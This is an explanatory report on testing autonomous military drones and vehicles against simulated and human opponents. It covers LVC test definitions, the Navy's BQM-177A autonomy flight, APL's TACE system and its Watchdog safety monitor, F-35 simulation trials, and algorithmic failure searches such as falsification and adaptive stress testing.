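# Testing AI-enabled autonomous systems against simulated and human opponents

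## What is live, virtual and constructive testing, and who counts as a live agent?

In adversarial testing, someone or something deliberately tries to make a system fail. Armed forces have long tested ships, aircraft and computer networks this way, and they now have to do the same with systems that act without a person at the controls. Testers learn little about how these systems would perform from trials without an opponent, because a drone may have to get past air defences, a driverless supply truck may meet people who want to stop it, and a software agent may work on a network that somebody is attacking.

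Realistic opponents are hard to provide, though. Aircraft and crews are expensive, and test range managers are wary of letting an unpredictable machine fly near people. Test organisations therefore increasingly use live, virtual and constructive (LVC) environments, which combine real equipment, people operating simulated equipment, and computer-generated forces in a single scenario. For example, a real drone can respond to a computer-generated enemy fighter. Most of the public material on LVC testing comes from the US military, with some from Britain.

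### Autonomous systems, AI and automation

An autonomous system chooses its own actions during a mission, without continuous human control. The system under test is the vehicle, aircraft or software agent whose behaviour a test examines.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from AI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In its usage, autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to get the task done. In the guidebook's example of a driverless ground vehicle, machine learning might interpret the camera images, a route planner built on hand-written rules might pick the road, and other software might combine their outputs to control braking and steering. An autonomous system need not contain any machine learning. Testers can score an AI component by itself,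 on its accuracy or speed, but they have to judge the whole system by whether it accomplishes its mission.

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, uses a distinction between automatic and autonomous systems that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, drew in 2012. An automatic system, such as an autopilot that holds a set altitude, answers a stimulus with a response that its designers fixed beforehand. An autonomous system, such as software that decides whether to chase an intruder or stay on station, has a method for solving problems and uses it to work out a response at run time.

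Testers can in principle check an automatic system's response to every condition in a table, but the table for an autonomous system would be too large to write. Scheidt and colleagues add that checking for one particular action would be the wrong measure, because the test should judge how the action affects the goals and limits set by the operator. That effect depends on how others, including adversaries, respond. Scheidt and colleagues ask testers to examine every possible response by every outside decision-maker, which no test programme could do. Any real test covers only some of those responses, so its results depend heavily on who or what selects the opponent's moves.

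The degree of human control can also change during a mission. The Department of Defense describes a human "in the loop" who approves each decision, a human "on the loop" who watches and steps in when something goes wrong, and a human "out of the loop" who does neither. In its example, a driverless vehicle drives itself on a clear road, then stops at a construction site and calls a remote operator. An opponent might gain as much by blocking that call as by confusing the vehicle. The department's guidebook covers only systems that act physically in the world, so it excludes software agents on computer networks, even those that choose their actions just as freely.

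### When testers test, and how the enemy behaves

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, to find faults and limits early enough to fix them. In operational testing, typical users operate the finished system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense expects this sequence to work poorly for autonomous systems because their uses are often too varied to test completely before delivery and many of the gravest failures are very rare. The department recommends that evaluation continue after a system enters service, with red teams trying to make it fail.

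A red team is a group of people assigned to think and act as the enemy. Its freedom to choose its actions varies from test to test. In a scripted test, the opponent follows a fixed plan whatever the system under test does. For example, two aircraft might approach from the north at a set time and height. Engineers can repeat the run after every software change and compare the results, but they may build a system that is good at beating the script. In free play, the opponent chooses its own actions within safety limits. This is closer to a real fight, but no two runs are quite alike. An adaptive opponent, whether a person or a program, changes its behaviour in response to the system under test.

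### Sorting the parts of a test

Most participants in an LVC environment can be classified by whether a real person is making the decisions and whether the equipment is real.

| Who decides during the run | Equipment | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Real | Live | A pilot flying a fighter as the enemy |
| A person | Simulated | Virtual | A pilot in a cockpit simulator |
| A computer | Simulated | Constructive | An enemy aircraft that software generates and steers |
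| A computer | Real | No name of its own | A drone that flies itself |

The last row is awkward because it describes what testers of autonomous systems want to examine. The three names suit military training, where soldiers and pilots operate the real equipment, so no fourth name is needed.

In its chapter on LVC testing, the Department of Defense defines the three terms by the kind of component involved. Live components are actual systems and real-world environments, which can include prototypes, personnel and places. Virtual components are simulated environments and systems, "often" with a person taking part. Constructive components are emulated or modelled systems in a synthetic environment. These definitions do not clearly separate virtual from constructive, because a simulator with nobody in it could still be virtual, and "simulated" and "emulated" differ little in meaning.

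The same guidebook's glossary takes different definitions from a 2014 Naval Postgraduate School work on Marine Corps training. It defines live simulation as individuals or teams operating their own equipment in the natural environment, which doesn't describe a pilotless aircraft well. It defines constructive simulation as wholly simulated forces that typically need inputs from real people, so an officer at a keyboard who orders a simulated company forward would be part of a constructive simulation.

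Scheidt and colleagues wrote their definitions for autonomous systems. The actual platform is the live part, testers driving simulated entities are the virtual part, and autonomous entities, friendly or hostile, are the constructive part. Under their version, the self-flying drone is live. The terms below follow this version because it is the most useful of the three here. Live equipment is real, whoever or whatever controls it. Virtual equipment is simulated and operated by a person. A constructive opponent's equipment and decisions both come from a computer, whether it runs a fixed script or an adaptive program.

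A live agent is a real person, or a real vehicle with its operator, taking part in a test while it runs, usually as the opponent. Live agents can take part in live, virtual or constructive testing. A pilot who plays the enemy from a simulator is a live agent, although the aircraft is virtual. The officer at the keyboard is also a live agent while making decisions during the run. A programmer who wrote the enemy's tactics a month earlier is not a live agent, and neither is a real target drone that steers itself.

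Some events involve real people but no live equipment. The US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment is a facility with cockpit simulators and domed displays. Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics* describes a demonstration there in which F-35 pilots flew simulated aircraft and used touch-screen tablets to control several simulated drones.

*The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 conference paper by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs from the British defence company QinetiQ, proposes a programme that shows how the mix of live, virtual and constructive testing can change as a system matures. The programme begins with simulation alone. Next, the autonomy software receives data from real aircraft while it is still on a development rig. In the third step, the autonomous aircraft flies over a real range but may not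 yet share airspace with crewed aircraft. Pilots in fast-jet simulators therefore fly in a virtual copy of the range, directed by range staff, and the autonomous aircraft receives their data as if their jets were real. Later, crewed and uncrewed aircraft both fly, at first in separate areas.

The simulator pilots in that third step are live agents in a friendly role, and pilots playing the enemy could use the same arrangement. However, the third step was still a plan. The connections QinetiQ had approval to use in 2019 carried data from the live range into the simulation. Using a simulated opponent requires sending data the other way, into the aircraft in flight, and Figueiredo and colleagues expected that to need case-by-case permission.

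### The Navy's test of 11 December 2025

A recent American test sent simulated opponents to real aircraft. The aircraft were BQM-177As, subsonic jet drones that Kratos builds for the US Navy as targets. They normally imitate anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Continues BQM-177 Target Drone Demos with Hivemind AI* (2026). The Navy has been using them as a cheap stand-in for its planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft intended to work alongside crewed fighters. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the drones.

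The Naval Air Systems Command's (NAVAIR) official account is *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026). Two BQM-177A drones flew at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California while connected to an LVC environment with a virtual F/A-18 fighter and two simulated adversary aircraft. The F/A-18 acted as mission lead and directed the drones to defend designated patrol locations. When the adversaries tried to enter those areas and threaten US forces, the drones responded as tasked. A Navy team lead said it was her team's first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote-control operator's visual range.

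The two drones were live, since they were real aircraft, but Hivemind flew them instead of a pilot. They were also the system under test, although the Navy was more interested in the software than in the airframe, which it was borrowing for the test.

The F/A-18 is harder to classify. The Navy and Shield AI (2026) both call it virtual, which in the strict sense would mean a person flew it from a simulated cockpit, but neither says that a person did. A third company, CTSI, supplied what NAVAIR calls the "pilot-vehicle interface", so somebody may well have given the drones their orders through a display, though this is a guess.

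NAVAIR calls the adversaries simulated and Shield AI calls them "constructive," so any live agent among the test's aircraft was on the friendly side.

Neither organisation reports whether the adversaries followed a script or reacted to the drones, how many runs took place, or how often an intruder got through. Both have an interest in a good result. Their accounts support the fairly narrow claim that software controlling real aircraft can respond in flight to simulated opponents. How the drones would do against a pilot trying to beat them remains unknown.

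The BQM-177A can also be the opponent in a test, such as a test of a ship's defences. At an earlier demonstration on 5 August 2025, two of the drones flew with a new layer of control software that turns mission-level commands into movements of the aircraft. Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025) notes that with this software the drone could fly more like a real threat in its old job as a target.

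### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The simulated fighters at Point Mugu were adversaries in the ordinary military sense of an opposing force whose mission conflicts with that of the system under test. In machine learning, "adversarial" describes an attack on a model. An attacker alters the model's input, for instance by painting a pattern on a truck so that an image classifier mislabels it, or corrupts its training data. In software testing, the word can also describe an algorithmic search for failures. A program runs a simulation many times, varies the weather, the timing or the paths of other vehicles, and uses the results to find the cases in which the system under test does worst. The other vehicles may be ordinary traffic, because this kind of search doesn't require an enemy.

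The Department of Defense does not clearly separate these kinds of testing. Its section on adversarial testing starts with simulated enemy forces, then covers "attack surfaces" and "attack vectors", which are computer security terms. The department recommends one technical paper there, a 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues on generating tests for autonomous vehicles in simulation. It lists attacks on AI models in a different section, alongside sensor failures and unexpected inputs. A statement that a drone has been through adversarial testing could refer to any of these.

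Results from one kind of test cannot replace results from another. A search might find that a drone loses track of an intruder when two aircraft cross at a certain angle in low sun, without showing that an enemy could arrange this. An image classifier might withstand every doctored picture, yet the drone might still follow a decoy away from the area it was supposed to guard. An opposing force is also only as useful as the assumptions behind it, and the Department of Defense warns that a test's assumptions about adversary behaviour may not match real threats. A constructive opponent has these assumptions built in before the run starts, whereas a person can drop them halfway through. This is a large part of the case for having people play the enemy, but testers at a US workshop in August 2023 asked how live agents should be incorporated.

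## How does a real vehicle meet simulated opponents on a test range?

A real drone, such as the BQM-177A in the Navy's test, cannot detect a fighter that exists only in a computer on the ground. Testers have to give the drone's software the data that its sensors would have produced if the fighter had been there. They then have to send the drone's actions back to the simulation so that the fighter can respond. They also have to keep the real drone inside the range while it reacts to simulated aircraft.

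The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed a system that does all of this, called Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments (TACE). The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center funded the work, and APL engineers have published much of the design.

### The loop between drone and simulation

TACE consists of a base station on the ground and a package of hardware and software aboard the vehicle. Suppose a drone is guarding an area and a simulated intruder approaches. In the account by Scheidt and colleagues, the sequence runs roughly like this:

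1. The synthetic forces generator, a simulation program in the base station, creates the intruder and moves it.
2. The base station checks the intruder's position against a rough model of the drone's sensors. If the drone could not possibly detect the intruder, the base station sends nothing, which saves radio capacity and computing power on board.
3. If the drone might detect the intruder, the base station radios the details to it. An onboard program, the Stimulator, runs a more detailed sensor model and turns the result into sensor data.
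4. The autonomy software receives these data and reacts, perhaps by turning towards the intruder. The real aircraft turns.
5. The drone radios its new position to the base station, and the synthetic forces generator updates the scenario. The intruder can now react to the turn.

*The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017), a paper on an enhanced version of TACE, explains why the aircraft carries a second sensor model. Ground computers can simulate hundreds of actors if they use simple models of movement. But what a camera can see depends on where the aircraft is and where the camera's swivelling mount is pointing, and only onboard equipment has this information without a radio delay. The ground station therefore handles the battle as a whole, and the aircraft handles the few actors near it. If a sensor has a range of one kilometre, the ground station doesn't send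 the aircraft reports on anything farther away.

In TACE, each simulated actor has a sensor model and a communications model, which determine what it could have detected or received from its allies. A decision program chooses the actor's next move from that information alone, so a simulated intruder can respond to the drone's position only if it could have detected the drone or received its position from an ally. Testers can also replace the decision program with a person, who sees the same information on a screen and so becomes a live agent with virtual equipment.

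APL used a simple decision program during development. Its actors could patrol, pursue, and avoid threats and collisions, but they didn't predict or plan ahead. An intruder could therefore react to the drone but couldn't set a trap that depended on the drone's next move. TACE accepts other decision programs, so it isn't limited to opponents this simple.

### Raw sensor data or ready-made tracks

An autonomous aircraft usually processes sensor data in stages. A camera produces images, perception software finds and labels the objects in them, and tracking software combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. Decision software then uses the tracks to choose what the aircraft does. Testers can insert a simulated opponent at the beginning of this chain or near its end.

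To insert a simulated opponent into the camera video, testers have to draw it in every frame at the right size, angle and brightness while both the aircraft and its camera are moving. The perception software then has to find it, as it would a real one. Inserting a track directly into the decision software is much easier, because that software needs little more than an identifier and a location.

The White Force Network is designed to add simulated targets after the aircraft's target recognition software has run, which Scheidt and colleagues say avoids the complexity of generating scenes in real time. Engineers built it for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments (CODE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to develop drones that work as a team when an enemy jams their communications. The network can also remove real targets. If a simulated missile destroys a real truck,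 the truck still appears in the drone's camera feed, so the network deletes every detection with that truck's identifier before it reaches the autonomy software. In 2017 the team was planning target insertion for the next phase of CODE.

Replacing the real sensor with a simulated one would also avoid the problem, but the aircraft would then have trouble detecting real objects, including other aircraft flying on the range.

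Tracks are enough to answer some questions, such as whether a drone chases an intruder or stays on station, or how two drones divide the work. But a test that inserts tracks skips the perception software, so it can't test deception aimed at that software. A camouflaged vehicle's track looks the same as any other vehicle's. Testers could add errors to the tracks by hand, for example by delaying a detection or attaching the wrong label, but they would have to know beforehand how the perception software responds to the deception, which is what they would need to learn from the test.

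Inserting raw data does test the perception software, but only on artificial images. The software may miss a simulated aircraft that it would have recognised in reality, or recognise one that it would have missed. A statement that a drone "detected" a simulated opponent therefore means little unless the reader knows at which stage of processing the opponent was inserted.

### Linking the equipment

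Range instruments, flight simulators and synthetic forces programs often come from different makers, and they need a common way to exchange data. Three standards come up repeatedly in this field:

- **Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS)** defines fixed message formats. Each simulator regularly announces the position, speed and actions of the entities that it controls.
- **High Level Architecture (HLA)** lets the participants agree on a shared description of their data. Common software then passes to each simulator the kinds of data that it has asked for.
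- **Test and Training Enabling Architecture (TENA)** is an American standard for test ranges. Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, describe it as an architecture and set of software tools for linking test, simulation and computing resources at different sites.

British ranges have used DIS. According to Figueiredo and colleagues, QinetiQ built a software bridge that translates messages from a range's control system into DIS. QinetiQ connected the Aberporth range in Wales to simulators at Farnborough in 2017, and demonstrated a more mature link from the Hebrides range, about 900 km away, in March 2019. In principle, any simulator that supports DIS could join from anywhere, given a suitable network and permission to connect.

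TACE uses TENA on the ground. Engineers don't commonly run TENA over radio links, so APL wrote its own gateway for messages to and from the aircraft. The gateway sends safety messages first, then sensor data and telemetry, then reports on its own status. An emergency stop command waits for at most one ordinary message.

### What a quarter of a second does

Data take time to travel around this loop, so the opponent's reported position can be out of date. If the gap between a drone and a simulated fighter is closing at 400 metres per second, and the drone's software is using a relative position that is 250 milliseconds old, the fighter is 100 metres closer than the software has it.

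Most of this error is easy to remove. Each report can include the fighter's velocity and the time of measurement, and the receiving computer can use them to estimate the fighter's current position by assuming it has flown straight at that velocity. This works well while the fighter flies straight. If it starts a 5 g turn just after the report, the estimate is off by half the acceleration times the square of the elapsed time. An acceleration of 5 g is about 49 metres per second squared, so the error is about 1.5 metres after 250 milliseconds (½ × 49 × 0.25²) and about 25 metres after one second.

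This matters more in tests at close range. From five kilometres away, 25 metres spans about 0.3 degrees, which would hardly affect a decision to intercept. From 500 metres, it spans almost 3 degrees, which could spoil a test of close manoeuvring.

The delay also applies in both directions. If each leg takes 250 milliseconds, the simulated fighter's response to the drone's turn reaches the drone half a second late, which may make the drone look better than it is. With a scripted opponent, testers could avoid the delay by storing the script on board the drone, because the opponent's movements are known in advance. They can't do this with the most realistic opponents, which choose their moves during the run.

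For this reason, Scheidt and colleagues require the White Force Network to deliver simulated data within one decision cycle of the autonomy software. Stale data could lead the aircraft to act on information that conflicts with what the other participants see, which could invalidate the test. CODE required more than 50 updates a second, so the gap in the 400-metres-per-second example closes by less than 8 metres between updates.

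The choice of radio protocol also affects which messages arrive and when. The gateway described in 2015 stored messages when the connection failed and sent them once it came back. The 2017 network instead drops some messages so that the rest arrive on time. This works better for position reports, since a newer report will soon replace a lost one.

### The Watchdog

TACE also includes a runtime monitor, which APL calls the Watchdog. This independent software watches the system under test and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. The Watchdog sits between the autonomy software and the autopilot, so it can cut off the autonomy software's commands and send its own.

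The Watchdog enforces no-go areas and limits on the aircraft itself, such as a maximum bank angle. It may also enforce a minimum distance from other real vehicles. Some no-go areas are fixed, such as everything outside the range boundary, but the test director or range safety officer can add or change others while the aircraft is flying. Test staff decide before the flight how the Watchdog should respond to each violation, often by flying the aircraft to a safe point and circling there. The test director then decides whether to resume, repeat the run or move on to another. Lutz and colleagues also required a direct remote-control link so that a person could still take over.

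The Watchdog has to keep working when other systems fail. It runs on board and does not need a radio link, because losing the link is one of the faults it handles. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, testers put it on a separate processor so that a crash in the autonomy software could not disable it. A patent by Scheidt (2016), *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, describes monitoring equipment that is even more independent, with its own navigation and radio separate from the vehicle's.

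Lowman and Van Besien (2017) explain in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* that APL based the first version of this monitor on software for a NASA solar probe. That software was designed to handle one fault at a time, but a drone may leave its area and come too close to another aircraft at the same moment. They proposed a new design that can recognise several violations at once and deal with the most urgent first. In simulation, it checked the aircraft's condition at an adjustable rate, set to once a second. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers almost 130 metres in that time.

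In early testing, the Watchdog's rules unexpectedly matched none of its defined states, so it issued no commands and left a simulated aircraft adrift. Lowman and Van Besien suggested proving mathematically, before each test, that at least one valid state always applies.

They also ran a simulation in which a hostile aircraft only chased the protected one. The pursued aircraft crossed the boundary repeatedly, and the Watchdog brought it back each time, before it more or less escaped. In adversarial testing, an opponent could therefore gain an advantage by driving the system under test against the edge of the range. Once the Watchdog takes over, the aircraft's movements no longer show what the autonomy software would have done, so testers learn that the software reached a safety limit but not who would have won.

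Other programmes have built different monitors. The one on CODE's aircraft passed only commands from an approved list and translated them into the autopilot's format. A faulty command sent directly to the autopilot would have had no effect because it would have been in the wrong format. QinetiQ's research software COMPACT applies fixed constraints such as airspace limits and rules of engagement. Figueiredo and colleagues argue that because COMPACT always produces the same output for the same input, officials could certify it and perhaps test the autonomy software less rigorously. COMPACT's constraints would make an airspace violation less likely, but obeying them does not ensure that a drone beats its opponent.

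### Trials at Aberdeen and after

APL first flew TACE at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. In the first phase, the system under test was a small Procerus Unicorn drone. The other real participants were a radio-controlled rotorcraft and a ground vehicle, and the base station added simulated ones. In the second phase, a small fixed-wing aircraft replaced the rotorcraft, and the simulated forces behaved more intelligently.

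The team designed the scenarios to push the autonomy software into breaking the safety rules. They tested no-go areas, minimum distances, a maximum bank angle and a takeover by ground controllers. In one run, the drone avoided the real vehicles while interacting with a simulated one. Scheidt and colleagues conclude that the Watchdog can prevent unsafe actions and that the simulated data accurately stimulated the drone's decisions. They were reporting on their own system, and their paper doesn't give the number of runs or a failure rate. The trials are stronger evidence that the loop works in flight than that the simulated opponents were good.

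CODE was tested on a larger scale in April and May 2017 at China Lake, California, where two contractors flew competing versions of its software on RQ-23 TigerShark drones. The White Force Network supplied simulated jammers and more TigerSharks, also simulated, running the same software. Scheidt and colleagues say the network met all the requirements drawn from the test scenarios. One of the most persistent difficulties was keeping the firewall and port settings consistent as the computers changed.

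The Navy's Atlantic Test Range was the first organisation to adopt TACE, but it wanted only the part that keeps drones inside their airspace. Edwards used more of the system. Lutz and colleagues report ten scenarios there with small Lynx aircraft. In one, two Lynxes searched for a simulated ground vehicle that followed a racetrack-shaped path and did not try to escape. When one Lynx found it, the other flew over to help and came too close to the first, so the Watchdog sent them to separate waiting points.

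Later flights concentrated on the Watchdog. Edwards' Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force collected data on TACE in February 2019, during what *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) describes as the unit's first autonomy flight test. That July the unit moved from an aircraft that flew at 30 knots to a 12-foot jet capable of about 250. Under the plan Casem describes in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, the autonomous aircraft would fly itself out of bounds, and TACE would take control and bring it to a safe point. The unit's chief engineer hoped to use TACE later as a safety net for autonomous air combat manoeuvres.

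ExecutiveGov (2023) reported in August that TACE was providing LVC environments and safety monitoring for Autonomy Prime, a programme of the Air Force's innovation arm, AFWERX. AFWERX also flew an Osprey MK III drone with TACE at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to ExecutiveGov, the testers had designed the autonomy software to fly out of its permitted airspace, but each time it was about to do so, the drone went to a safe point instead. The Watchdog stopped the software from leaving, so Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* is wrong to credit the aircraft's AI with making the right decision. The flight was a good test of the monitor, but it involved no opponent.

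### When everything is simulated

Some tests, such as those of the F-35 fighter, need more opponents than any range can provide. The US military built the Navy's Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Patuxent River in Maryland partly to solve this problem. Its networked simulators let pilots fly together against simulated threats.

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees operational testing independently of the programmes, required the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) for the F-35's initial operational test. According to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, the JSE could supply modern types of threat, in greater densities and with capabilities that open-air ranges did not have. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* also cites DOT&E's view that no open-air range could present such dense and complex defences over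 a wide enough area.

Pilots flew 64 trials there in September 2023, the final 42 per cent of the mission trials that the operational test required. According to Aviation Week, 11 trials tested defence against enemy aircraft, 22 tested defence against cruise missiles, and 31 combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences. Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023) reported that the trials covered all three versions of the F-35 and finished on 21 September.

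Full simulation removes the radio link to a flying aircraft, the range boundary and the risk of a collision, but the system under test is then a model, and an error in that model affects every result. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the JSE entered the trials with 65 deficiencies against its requirements. The Air Force accepted it as a supplement to open-air testing, not a replacement, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*. The problem of validation, or whether a simulation matches reality closely enough, applies equally to the simulated half of a TACE test.

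The F-35 has a pilot, so these trials did not test an autonomous system. The JSE has since hosted simulated autonomous aircraft at least once, in the demonstration where F-35 pilots directed drones from tablets. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, written in 2025, calls the JSE a great asset for testing the F-35 and "other aircraft", without specifying whether these would have pilots. It is unclear whether testers have used the JSE to judge how an autonomous aircraft's own software fights.

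## Why must the opponent adapt, and how can an algorithm supply one?

A scripted test measures a system's average success rate over scenarios that testers chose in advance. But an enemy who finds one tactic that beats the system can keep using it, however high that average is.

Let p(a) be the probability that the system succeeds against tactic a, and let w(a) be the share of test runs in which the opponent uses that tactic. The scripted test estimates

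average success = Σ w(a) × p(a), summed over the tactics in the script.

An enemy who can choose freely looks for

worst-case success = min p(a), taken over every tactic the enemy could use.

Suppose a drone has to keep intruders out of an area. It succeeds 95 per cent of the time against tactic A, a fast approach at high altitude, and 90 per cent of the time against tactic B, a slow approach at low altitude. The test script uses A in 90 per cent of the runs and B in 10 per cent, so the average success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.945. The script does not include tactic C, in which one intruder lures the drone away and another enters behind it. The drone succeeds against C only 20 per cent of the time, so an enemy who finds this tactic and keeps using it will get through far more often than the test result suggests.

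More runs of the same script would only measure 0.945 more precisely. Adding C might not reveal the problem either. If the testers used A in 80 per cent of the runs and B and C in 10 per cent each, the average would still be 0.87, so they would also have to report the result for each tactic.

The worst case is a pessimistic measure, because a real enemy may not think of C or may not have a second aircraft. But an enemy who keeps losing with A has a reason to try something else, and the script's weights then no longer match the tactics the drone will face. Testers can't see what happens after the enemy switches if their simulated opponent never changes tactics.

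Testers can't try every tactic, so they have to search. A search that finds a tactic with a success rate of 0.40 shows that the worst case is 0.40 or lower. A search that finds no weakness shows much less, because it may have missed one. Four kinds of algorithm can do the searching:

| Method | What the algorithm chooses | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary search | The scenario, before each run | Nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes |
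| Falsification | The scenario, before each run | The lowest margin of safety |
| Adaptive stress testing | Disturbances at each step of a run | The likeliest path to a failure |
| Learned opponent | Its own moves during the run | The most wins against the system under test |

Boundary search and falsification adapt between runs, using each result to choose the next scenario. Adaptive stress testing works step by step, but it produces a fixed sequence of events that testers can replay. A learned opponent is a program that keeps choosing moves during the run, so it can respond to whatever the system under test does.

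### Searching for the edge of good performance

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built TACE, also developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). It helps testers decide which scenarios are worth the cost of a live run. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes how RAPT searches for performance boundaries, places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome.

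Their example is an underwater vehicle that has to reach a waypoint, avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel to get to a recovery point. Two simulated scenarios differed only in the position of one obstacle, at 0.80 on the horizontal scale in one and 0.79 in the other. The vehicle collided in one scenario, and in the other it avoided the obstacle, estimated that the detour would use too much fuel, and gave up on the waypoint.

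RAPT finds such pairs as follows:

1. Test engineers specify what can vary, such as obstacle positions or ocean currents, and how to score each run.
2. The tool runs a first batch of simulations and fits a surrogate model, a quick approximation that predicts the scores of scenarios it has not yet run.
3. It picks new scenarios where the predicted scores vary most and where it has few samples so far. It runs these, updates the surrogate model and repeats the step.
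4. When the simulations are finished, it groups the runs by outcome and pairs up neighbouring scenarios from different groups.

The third step balances sampling near known boundaries with filling gaps. Sampling only near known boundaries would miss others elsewhere, and only filling gaps would waste runs in places where the outcome never changes.

Random effects make boundaries harder to find. Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times, with errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in one run, stayed safe but failed its mission in another, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule in a third.

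If a scenario succeeds with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. A search for high variance therefore concentrates on scenarios where success and failure are about equally likely. When the noise is slight, these scenarios form a narrow band around the true boundary. As the noise grows, the band widens until it covers the whole test space, and the search then does no better than sampling evenly.

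Mullins and colleagues dealt with this by grouping runs by continuous measurements, such as the vehicle's closest distance to a waypoint, instead of by pass or fail. The boundaries they found stayed in place even when the navigation error was so large that the vehicle consistently missed its target. They were also more informative. In one pair of runs based on pass or fail, the vehicle behaved the same way both times except that it touched a no-go area in one run, while in a pair based on distances it made a different decision about when to go home.

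These simulations had no enemy in them, but an enemy could use the same information. If a slightly different obstacle makes the vehicle abandon its mission, an enemy might stop it without firing a shot by anchoring a barge in the right place. Engineers can apply RAPT to any simulation with adjustable parameters, and an enemy's starting position could be one of them.

Testers have taken the method beyond simulation. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, reports that naval test facilities used RAPT, and that his team ran field tests developed with it on an underwater vehicle at the Keyport naval test site. In 2025 the Department of Defense included automated boundary testing among its recommended methods for planning tests, listing it separately from adversarial testing.

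### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a run that breaks a stated requirement. Engineers first write the requirement in a formal language so that a computer can calculate, from a record of each run, whether the system met it and by what margin.

For a driverless car, the requirement might be that the car always stays more than two metres from every object. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest object at time t, the margin for a scenario x is

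margin(x) = min over t of (d(t) − 2).

If the car's closest approach is 3.5 metres, the margin is 1.5. If it is 1.2 metres, the margin is −0.8 and the car has broken the requirement. Falsification searches for the scenario with the lowest margin, and any scenario with a negative margin is a counterexample. If a requirement has two parts, its margin is the smaller of their margins when both must hold and the larger when either is enough.

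A pass-or-fail score is the same for a car that missed a pedestrian by 20 metres and one that missed by 20 centimetres. The margin shows that the second scenario is closer to a failure, so the search algorithm can try others like it.

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes one such experiment. A simulated car drove down a one-way street between parked cars while a pedestrian stepped out, crossed most of the road and turned back. The car detected objects using a camera and a neural network. The experimenters could vary 16 things, including the colours and models of the other cars, the pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, and whether there was fog.

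Dividing each continuous quantity into four steps gave about 31 billion combinations. Tuncali and colleagues started with a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. The array covered all 2,562 pairs in 47 tests. They then took the most promising of these and used simulated annealing to vary the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of two cars. This method makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score, but early on it sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

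They compared this with two simpler methods, giving each method 20 trials of 200 simulations. On average, the covering array with simulated annealing came closest to its target. The covering array followed by random changes came second, and purely random choice came last.

They looked for the margin closest to zero, meaning a near miss or a collision at very low speed, rather than the lowest margin. Serious collisions were easy to find because the car's controller was simple, and the designers would have learned little from many of them, since no driver can avoid a pedestrian who steps out a metre ahead. This made the experiment closer to boundary search. In one case, the neural network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the simulated car steered round it. Annealing changed the positions and speed but kept the colours and models the same, and turned the near miss into a rear-end collision.

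Later work has made the method easier to use and changed how it searches. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) extended the experiment and came with a public software toolbox. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring a higher numerical reward. The program chose a scenario's settings and received a higher reward the further an adaptive cruise controller strayed from its requirement.

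In a military test, the requirement might be that no intruder comes within ten kilometres of a ship. The search would then vary the intruders' routes and timing to bring the closest one nearer to the ship. But the search only looks for violations of the requirements the engineers wrote down. A drone that kept every intruder at eleven kilometres by firing at a fishing boat would still have a positive margin unless the engineers had included a rule against that.

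### Adaptive stress testing

A search for failures can succeed too easily by finding crashes that no automated driver could prevent, such as when an oncoming car swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat everything outside the system under test as a series of disturbances, which might include gusts of wind, sensor errors or the actions of other pilots. A model gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x in the current situation s. The probability of a whole path is the product of these values. The algorithm works with their logarithms, which it can add up, and looks for the path that maximises

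Σ log p(x | s), provided that the path ends in a failure.

Suppose one path to a collision needs three events with a probability of 0.1 each. The product of the probabilities is 0.001, and the sum of their natural logarithms is about −6.9. A second path needs two events with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.0001. Here the product is 0.000025 and the sum is about −10.6. The algorithm ranks the first path higher, although both end in a collision.

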